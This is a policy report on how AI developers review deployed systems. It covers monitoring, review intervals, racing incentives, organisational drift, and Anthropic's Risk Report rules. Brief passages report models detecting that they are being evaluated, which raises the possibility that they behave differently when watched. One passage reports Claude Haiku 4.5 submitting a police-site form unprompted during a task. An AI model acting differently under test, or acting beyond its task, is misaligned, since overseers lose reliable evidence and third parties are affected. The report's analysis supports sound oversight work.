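# Safety review of AI systems after deployment, and what commercial pressure does to it

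## What a safety review after deployment is

A safety review after deployment is a dated assessment of an AI system that people already use. It ends with a judgement on whether the system's risks are acceptable given how the developer currently deploys it. Deployment means putting a model or product into practical use by people outside the team that built it. In the best-known cases, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, a company runs a large model on computers it controls, and customers reach the model through an app or through a programming interface that they use to build their own products. Deployment is internal when a developer's own staff use a model for real work, whether or not the public ever gets it.

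Most of the safety work that outsiders can see happens before release. Developers test a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Several developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks and decide on deployment. After release, the incentives change as customers come to depend on the product, revenue grows with use, and rivals release their own models. Delaying or restricting the system becomes costly. This report calls these incentives commercial pressure. It is hard to judge whether commercial pressure weakens reviews without defining terms first, because a company can check a system more often but less well.

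### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so tests can only sample its behaviour. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If the chatbot then handles ten million conversations a day after release, it will give about a hundred dangerous answers daily. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this variability in answers among the reasons for measuring systems after release. The report comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST.

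Testers may also test a weaker system than the one the public uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluation can give the model less computing time per answer, fewer attempts or poorer tools than it will have in later use. It adds that small differences in the wording of a prompt can change the results, and that most such tests measure what a model can do, not the harm it does in use.

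A system can also change after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to two models already on the market, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum on Luna dated October 29. Outsiders can extend a released model by connecting it to tools or adding software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) observe in *Deployment corrections* that such extensions can arrive quickly, whereas a new base model takes months to develop. New uses can also lead to behavior that a tester would be unlikely to anticipate. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

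The last difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave as the testers want. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues could raise this only as a possibility, for deceptive models. By 2026 Rao and colleagues could cite cases in which models had detected that they were being evaluated. It is still only a suspicion that such models behave differently in ordinary use, but running more tests they can recognise will not settle the question.

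### One system, from release to correction

GPT-5 is a fairly good example of this sequence. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, it knew its tests had a gap, and it said in the system card that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. On October 3, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts, it updated ChatGPT's default model. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated October 27, OpenAI claimed that responses falling short of the behaviour it wanted had dropped by 65–80%. The repeated evaluations it published with the claim compare the default models of August 15 and October 3, 49 days apart.

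The new version was a patch, a change to the model that leaves the product running. OpenAI also changed the product around the model by rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, widening access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks in long sessions. It then added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard set of tests, and by the time of the next version, GPT-5.1, its pre-deployment review included tests for both.

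The 65–80% figure comes from OpenAI itself and is relative, so how many users still got a bad answer depends on the rate before the update. The case was also easy to monitor, because OpenAI knew at launch where its tests were limited. When nobody foresaw a problem, much depends on the detection lag, which is the time between when the problem starts and when the developer discovers it.

### What a developer can do about a finding

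O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote for a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sort the possible responses into five classes and call them deployment corrections:

- **User restrictions:** block particular people or groups, or admit only an approved list.
- **Frequency limits:** cap the number of prompts, calls to outside software, end users or applications.
- **Capability restrictions:** filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, limit how far it can act alone, or stop customers from retraining it.
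- **Use-case restrictions:** bar high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** take the model off the market, cut its power, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent reviewer approves.

A rollback, which replaces the current model with an earlier version, belongs near the end of this list. It helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

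The framework has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. In one of its invented scenarios, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. This makes autonomous agent software practical, and it spreads. Journalists then discover that people are using it to destabilise a small country's government. Following a plan for such cases, the company's security team restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved, safety-critical customers such as emergency services, and informs the authorities. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking. The company learned of the problem from the press, and because it had changed a usage limit rather than the model, a review of the model alone would have found nothing new.

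Microsoft fully withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta did the same with its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had built on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will grow less willing to withdraw a model as customers come to depend on it more, because a shutdown breaks customers' applications and may send those customers to a competitor. All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't enforce most of these corrections.

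### Monitoring, review and audit

CAISI uses "monitoring" broadly. Rao and colleagues define it as "any type of measurement", continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. They treat the post-deployment period as starting once a system is at least partly in operation. They cover only the system and the components that interact with it directly, not wider trends such as the spread of AI through the economy. They drew six categories of monitoring from three workshops and 87 papers.

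| Category | Question | Example of what one might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Decline in performance over time |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Speed and downtime |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How users change their behaviour |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Signs of misuse or deceptive behaviour |
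| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Breaches of usage policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups suffer more harm |

A company that logs every outage can still know little about misuse. A claim that a developer "monitors" its products is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of monitoring.

General risk management distinguishes monitoring from review more sharply. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines monitoring as continual checking for change from a required or expected level of performance. A review determines whether its subject is suitable, adequate and effective for its objectives. An audit must be systematic, independent and documented. Under the standard, accepted risks are also subject to both monitoring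 and review, so on this view a decision to release a system creates a duty to keep checking the risks that were accepted.

One participant in the CAISI workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit. In ChatGPT's case, a weekly count of conversations that show signs of distress would be monitoring. If OpenAI's staff used that count, together with repeated tests and user complaints, to decide by a set date whether the default model was acceptable as deployed, that would be a safety review. If someone outside the responsible team then checked whether bad responses had really fallen by 65–80%, that would be an audit. The 170 experts were not auditors in this sense, because they helped make the improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers only audits by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information.

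### Interval, coverage, depth and independence

The review interval is the time between one full safety review and the next. Developers can set it in calendar time or tie it to growth in the computing power used in training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts either, and it gave one framework 0% for evaluation frequency because the framework specified neither. The developer had written that it typically repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training, which sets no date for reviewing a model already in use. A trigger is an event, such as an incident or a jump in capability, that prompts a review before the interval ends. Brundage and colleagues want both scheduled and triggered reviews, with continuous automated checks in between, because an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They also want findings to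 lapse automatically once key assumptions no longer hold.

Coverage is a share, so a coverage figure is meaningless without its denominator. If a developer has ten deployed models and reviews the two most popular, which carry 90% of its traffic, it has covered 20% of its models or 90% of its traffic. Either way, it may have looked at only one kind of harm. Counting by customer traffic also gives a model used only internally a weight of zero, although Brundage and colleagues stress that systems that never reach the public can cause harm.

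A review's depth is how thoroughly reviewers examine the part it covers, which depends on expert time, access and the quality of the tests. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies suggesting that assessors who see only a model's outputs miss too many of its risks. Deeper access raises security concerns for the developer, however, and there is no agreed balance. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

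A review can be done by the product team, a separate internal team or an outside body, each more independent than the last. Research that Ziosi and colleagues review found that many assessments called "external" were in fact hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results.

### When a change counts as slippage

Slippage is a fall in the timeliness, coverage, depth or independence of review without a matching fall in risk to justify it. It can be hard to tell whether an ordinary change in how a company runs its reviews counts as slippage.

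Suppose a review that used to take six weeks now takes two because software runs and scores the tests. The change is an efficiency gain if the fast review catches what the slow one caught, even though it uses fewer expert hours, which are part of a review's depth. To judge that, one would want the developer to have run both reviews on the same system at least once, preferably with known faults planted in it, and to say where the saved hours went. Brundage and colleagues favour automation where it is feasible, partly because others can then repeat the procedure. Automation is more doubtful for tests that rest on human judgement. A developer that replaced mental-health experts with a scoring program, for example, would need evidence that the program agrees with them.

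A review that takes place on the due date but with half the test attempts and no outside experts is slippage, unless the risk has also fallen, for instance because the developer has cut off the model's access to tools or withdrawn it from high-stakes uses. This form of slippage is the hardest to see from outside because the review is on time, and since weaker testing finds less, the results may even look better than before. A comparison with the previous review would settle whether it has happened, if it covered which tests were run, the number of attempts and expert hours, the access testers had, and the reason for each cut. Repeating last year's work exactly can also amount to a shallower review if the product has since gained tools that the old tests don't cover.

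Delaying a review to improve the tests is the awkward case, partly because "delay" can also mean holding back a new model. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that November, delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, and moved technical staff to safety work. These decisions delay new models, but they don't take existing models out of use or change the dates for reviewing them.

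When a developer postpones the review of a deployed system, people keep using the system based on an old judgement. Better tests later do not lower the risk now, so under the definition the delay is slippage in timeliness until the review happens, even if the deeper review proves worth the wait. The developer can avoid this slippage by running the old tests on the due date and the new ones when they are ready, or by limiting use and freezing updates in the meantime. Judging a particular delay requires knowing whether the developer set a new date before the old one passed, what changed in the product while the review was pending, and whether the improved tests ever arrived.

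## Models of how often to review and why growth matters

A company that fully reviewed its chatbot every day would spend a lot of money and find very little, while one that reviewed it every five years would leave some faults in place for years. Engineers who look after standby generators have a similar problem, because nobody notices that an idle generator has failed until somebody checks it or the power goes out. They have worked out how to choose the interval between checks, and their mathematics can also be used to work out how that interval should change as a product grows. Whether a company has any reason to review its product that often depends on who pays for the harm, what its rivals do and how it rewards its staff.

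### The best interval

Suppose that faults arise in a deployed system at an average rate λ, and that each one does harm h per week until someone finds it. A full review costs c, takes place every T weeks, and finds every fault, which the developer then fixes at once. A fault is as likely to arise early in an interval as late, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The developer therefore spends c/T a week on reviews, while undetected faults do λhT/2 of harm a week:

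Cost per week = c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval saves on reviews but adds to the harm. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which happens at

T* = √(2c/λh)

Suppose four faults arise a year, each does 10 units of harm a week, and a review costs 50 units, where a unit might be $1,000. The best interval between reviews is then about 11.4 weeks, and the total cost of harm and reviews is about 8.8 units a week. A developer that waits twice as long raises the total by only 25%, but the harm doubles from 4.4 to 8.8 units a week while spending on reviews halves. That matters a good deal if the people harmed are not the ones who save the money.

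The square-root formula is well established in reliability engineering. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, notes that the formula has the same form as the rule for how often a business should reorder stock. The chapter's basic model is a single unit that fails once and is then replaced. The formula is only approximate for such a unit, and the exact interval with the numbers above is about 10 weeks.

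Faults may be more common just after an update. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* handles changing risk by treating checks as frequent enough to be described by a continuous density. When the loss is proportional to the time a fault goes unnoticed, the best frequency of checks is proportional to the square root of the failure rate. So if faults are four times as common in the month after a major update, reviews should be twice as frequent that month. This supports having events such as updates trigger reviews, in addition to those held on fixed dates. The paper also gives a solution for when the probability of failure is unknown, as it probably is for a developer with a new kind of product.

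*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system whose failures eventually produce symptoms even if nobody inspects it. Similarly, users will complain about a chatbot that has become rude. Reviews matter more for faults that users are unlikely to report, such as helping customers commit fraud.

Real reviews also miss faults. If each review finds a given fault with probability d, the first review comes on average half an interval after the fault appears, and the review that catches it comes on average 1/d − 1 intervals after that. The mean delay is therefore T(1/d − 1/2). If reviews take place every 11.4 weeks and each catches half the faults, a fault lasts about 17 weeks on average instead of 5.7, and the best interval falls to 6.6 weeks. A developer that switches from thorough reviews to ones that are twice as frequent but catch only half the faults raises its mean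 delay from 5.7 weeks to about 8.6.

This calculation assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the developer runs the same tests each time, those tests may keep missing the same fault, and reviewing more often won't help. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* derives exact schedules for inspections that take time and can fail, but no schedule can compensate for a test that can't detect the fault.

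### Who pays for a longer interval

Suppose use of the product quadruples, which is plausible for a popular AI system. Each fault then affects four times as many people, so h rises from 10 to 40 and the best interval halves to 5.7 weeks. Growth may also bring new features and new kinds of customers, which would raise λ and shorten the interval further.

The company may also count lost sales as a cost of review if a review delays updates or leads to restrictions, and those losses grow with the business. If c also quadruples, from 50 to 200, the best interval returns to 11.4 weeks. The company then reviews as often as it did before the growth, but undetected faults do 17.5 units of harm a week instead of 4.4.

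Whether c rises this much depends on how the company runs the review. Staff time and computing don't quadruple just because a product has four times as many users. Lost sales might, but only if the review interrupts the business, and a company can often test a copy of a model while customers keep using the original. Some of the lost sales go to a rival, so they are a cost to the company but not to society as a whole. Someone who weighed everybody's costs would leave those sales out of c and choose an interval nearer to 5.7 weeks.

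The developer also bears only part of h. It suffers when customers leave, sue or complain in public, but users and strangers bear the rest of the harm. If the developer bears a share s of the harm and the full cost of reviews, its best interval between reviews is T*/√s. With the original numbers, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm would review every 23 weeks rather than every 11.4, and one that bears a hundredth would wait more than two years between reviews.

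*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why the share may be small. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't pay less for a risky one. Harm often falls on people who bought nothing. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to hurt the accused than the buyer. Liability is also limited to what a company can pay, so the company may give too little weight to a very large disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they use the assumption to study a bad case.

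For the worst harms, it may be better to limit the chance of an unnoticed fault than to minimise average cost. *Inspection Policies* also looks for the longest interval that keeps a standby generator's chance of having failed, at the moment of a power cut, below a fixed limit. If dangerous faults in an AI system arise once every five years on average, and the developer accepts at most a 5% chance that one is present and unnoticed at a random moment, it has to review the system about every 27 weeks. This calculation doesn't include the cost of a review, so lost sales can't lengthen the interval, though the company may be tempted to raise the limit because of them.

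### What a fixed sample can miss

Growth affects coverage as well as timing. Suppose that reviewers read a random sample of 20,000 conversations a day and find none that are harmful. The "rule of three", a statistical shortcut, then puts an upper limit on the harmful rate of 3/20,000, or 0.015%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one harmful conversation more than 95% of the time. With the same sample and result, this limit allows for up to 1,500 unseen harmful conversations a day if the system handles ten million, and up to 6,000 if it handles 40 million.

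These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. If the true rate is one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, as in the earlier chatbot example, reviewers who read 20,000 conversations a day will take about five days, on average, to find one. In that time, the chatbot gives about 500 dangerous answers at ten million conversations a day, and about 2,000 at 40 million.

To keep the number of unseen cases at 500, the company would have to read 80,000 conversations a day. Sampling therefore has to grow in proportion to use to hold that number steady, whereas the frequency of full reviews has to grow only with the square root of use. The calculation also relies on reviewers recognising harm when they read it. If they recognise only half of it, the upper limit doubles to 0.03%.

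### Racing and cooperating

A developer that would itself suffer in a disaster may still cut corners if it fears losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety; otherwise it causes a disaster.

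Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so that at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team then picks the level of safety that is best for it given what the others pick, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

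| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and extra teams both raise the risk in this model. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. But extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took few precautions.

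The model fits reviews after release only loosely. It has one race with one winner, and the outcome depends on that winner's precautions at a single moment, with no chance to find and fix a fault later. Several chatbot companies compete at once, over years, and they can repair a product while people use it. Precautions in the model also always reduce speed. A review of a product already on sale slows work on the next one only if it takes engineers or computers away from that work or leads to restrictions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertain information, unequal enmity and gradual adjustment.

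The release delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 do not refute the model. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead, so a company that is well ahead can delay a release. A delay by a company with a close rival would be harder to explain with this model.

Askell and colleagues assume only that being first brings some advantage, not that the race has a finishing line. They treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all kept up their standards but each expects to gain by lowering its own. Suppose that two developers each earn 3 if both keep up thorough reviews and 1 if both cut them. If only one cuts them, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Whatever the other does, each developer earns more by cutting its reviews, so both cut them and each earns 1.

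Now suppose customers punish a company that cuts its reviews while its rival does not, so that the company cutting reviews earns 2 instead of 4. A developer then expects to earn more by keeping up its reviews if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Askell and colleagues identify five things that help companies cooperate: trust, a large gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that exploits the others, and a heavy loss if nobody cooperates. They think the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and the market have made unsafe products expensive for the companies.

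The argument is weaker if being first is worth little, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also concede that modelling a single round of play may be too pessimistic, since real companies meet again and can retaliate. Trust is particularly difficult with reviews, though, because a company can't easily tell whether a rival's punctual review was thorough, so some outside check may be necessary. Askell and colleagues note that people generally regard the US nuclear operators' own inspection body as more successful than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, and suggest that this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a regulator that can impose penalties.

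Information makes things worse in one model while openness helps in the other because the two models deal with different kinds of information. News that a rival has almost caught up in capability gives a developer a reason to hurry, while good evidence that the rival still does thorough reviews means the developer is at less of a disadvantage if it keeps doing them too.

### What managers can measure

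Inside a company, people divide their attention between reviews and other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker put more effort into it and less into the others. Their main example is the debate over paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

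They prove a stronger result for a builder who works on someone's home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the owner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus, because any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into it. The proof assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work willingly, and that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.

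Because a review's depth is harder to measure than its date, a manager who rewards staff for finishing reviews on schedule should expect punctual reviews that look at less. The incentive to look at less is probably stronger when reviewers also build the product, because launch dates and sales are easy to measure too, and growth raises the value of a successful launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another, with weaker ones. For an AI company, that would mean a separate review team on fixed pay, even if everyone involved is honest.

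The theory applies less well where one task helps another. Engineers who build better error-tracing tools to ship faster may also make reviews more thorough, and rewarding them for shipping would then do some good. The theory also concerns individual workers' pay, so applying it to whole teams is a guess, although researchers have studied related incentives in experiments on auditors.

### Drift towards the edge

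Reviews can also weaken without anyone deciding that they should. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures people at work as moving within a space bounded by business failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push to lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. Everyday variation in how people do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, gives them many chances to find methods that save money or effort.

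Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence. If one layer fails, nothing visible happens because the others still work, which is partly why nobody notices. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different departments and companies had made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. In an AI company, one team might halve its tests because another team monitors the traffic, while the monitoring team reads fewer conversations because it believes the tests are thorough.

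Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This is some evidence that the theory is coherent, but not that real organisations often behave this way.

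The best-known study of drift is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 when the rubber-like seals in a booster rocket failed. NASA had seen damage to these seals for years. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Each accepted flight then helped set the standard for the next. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

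Production pressure is only part of her explanation. PSNet (2005), a US health agency's patient-safety website, summarises two other causes from her 1996 book: knowledge stayed in separate parts of the organisation, and staff played down or explained away unwelcome test results. An AI company could have both problems even without competitors.

Critics of drift theories usually object that drift is easy to see only afterwards. Vaughan's own research partly supports this objection. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that NASA managers had broken rules, and Vaughan began with the same view. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how, in the thirteenth month of her work, she examined three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that all of them had complied with NASA's rules at the time. She concluded that the accident resulted from a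 mistake, not misconduct. If so, an inspector who had gone to NASA in 1985 to look for broken rules might well have found nothing wrong.

Rasmussen's evidence also has a selection problem, because he drew on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and organisations that cut the same corners without an accident don't appear in such reports. Some of them may have been right to relax. A developer that shortens its reviews after several clean results could be drifting towards danger, or it could be learning that the product is safer than it feared. The second explanation calls for some caution because, by the rule of three, even 30 launches in a row without a loss are compatible with a true loss rate of one in ten.

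A developer can notice drift more easily as it happens if it writes down, before each review, which results would lead it to restrict the product. It can also compare each review with the first one as well as the previous one. Six successive 10% cuts to the number of tests may each look minor, but together they leave just over half of the original tests.

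## What developers have promised about review intervals

Drift is easier to see in a written rule than in daily work, because anyone can compare two versions of the rule. AI developers' safety frameworks include written rules about when to evaluate models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as an element these policies share. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. Some of the timing rules set the interval in months. Others depend on the computing power used in training or on whether a model reaches a new level of ability, and a model already in public use may go a long time without meeting either condition.

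### Three days late

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, instead called for evaluation after every fourfold rise in "effective compute" or every six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. Effective compute combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both quadruples it.

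Anthropic extended its evaluation interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, according to its page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). It also clarified the interval's ambiguous definition. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. It wrote that the extra days had improved the evaluations by giving its teams time to refine their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the three-month rule had pushed teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods.

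A less charitable reading is that Anthropic missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed. It was three days late and extended the interval by about 90 days, when a week's grace would have covered the miss. The same review found three other shortfalls. Anthropic had replaced the test tasks named in the policy, left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations, and, in one domain, had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. It then reworded the passage about test tasks and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. The missing techniques were the only shortfall it addressed by changing its practice alone, as it began to track such gaps. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

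Both readings fit the facts, and which is closer to the truth depends on how much better the slower evaluations were. The previous section's formula for reviews that miss faults gives a rough idea, though it simplifies by treating a dangerous new capability like any other fault. If an evaluation every three months catches a given problem half the time, the problem lasts 4.5 months on average. Evaluations every six months would have to catch it 80% of the time to match that average. If the quicker evaluations already caught more than two-thirds of problems, even perfect evaluations every six months would leave problems in place for longer. Anthropic gave no detection rates with its explanation, so its reason is plausible but unproven.

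Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that it was three days late, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering. But because of the extension, an evaluation that finished after three months and three days, too late under the September 2024 rule, would have been well within the limit in November.

### How a Risk Report works

The two 2025 updates did not change the six-month interval. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its latest model had crossed one of its thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the combined risk from the company's models. Of the promises in these frameworks, this one comes closest to what this report defines as a safety review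 after deployment.

Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. The second report, whose publication on August 14 was reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), had a coverage date of July 15, 30 days earlier. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on LessWrong, points out that the report did not have to cover Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic had not yet released it on that date.

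Each report covers every model in public use on its coverage date. It covers an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report, because it might either pursue harmful goals in a high-stakes setting or automate research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction. The August report covered an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic did not plan to release.

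The company's own specialists then draft the report. They describe how each kind of catastrophe might happen, what the evaluations found and which safeguards are in place. They estimate the remaining risk and say whether the benefits justify it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

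Each Risk Report must also cover the period since the last one, discussing noteworthy changes in safeguards, including temporary ones, and any decision to start using a riskier model internally. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy deviations. This may be the policy's most useful clause for detecting slippage, because it obliges the company to compare its current practice with what it said before.

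The chief executive, who also answers for sales and release dates, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Their decision is final unless the report relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' AI already poses. In that case, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

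Anthropic published its first report in February 2026 and its second about six months later, at the long end of its promised range. The next is due by February 14, 2027. A model released on July 16, the day after the last coverage date, might not be covered by a Risk Report for almost seven months.

Two kinds of off-cycle update partly fill this gap. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models do. However, Anthropic decides what is significant, and neither requirement covers an old model that becomes riskier because customers have found a new use for it or connected it to new tools.

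Anthropic's successive intervals of three months, six months and three to six months don't all refer to the same kind of review, so they shouldn't be read as one rule that was relaxed and then partly restored. The 2024 interval applied to tests for dangerous capabilities and was measured by improvements to a model. Risk Reports are due by the calendar and cover both safeguards and capabilities for all public models at once. The longest permitted gap is still six months, but Anthropic must now do more work within it.

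### When outsiders must look

Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if they leave a reader unable to meaningfully judge whether to agree with the report's conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases.

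When a review is compulsory, the reviewer receives the report with only the redactions the law requires, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The company's leaders, board or trust decide whether a report counts as significantly redacted, and employees who have read the full text can object. Until July 2026 those employees included all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 lowered the minimum to 200 people. Anthropic explained that some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change may also leave fewer people able to tell whether the public has seen enough.

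In his blog commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust had not requested an external review of the August report, and urges it to request one next time. METR did examine one section, on automated research, as part of a wider assessment that Anthropic had agreed to. It had also reviewed the same section of the February report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence for the February review included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

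METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5, 83 days after the August report. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

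Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

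As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But together they make it unclear whether the next Risk Report will need an external review. Version 3.4 defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any particular model does. But a company can also meet the threshold by expecting automated research to double the speed of AI progress, which is close to what Anthropic told investors. A strict reader could conclude that external review is now compulsory if the next report is heavily redacted, while a lenient one could conclude that the first condition, having a highly capable model, is still unmet.

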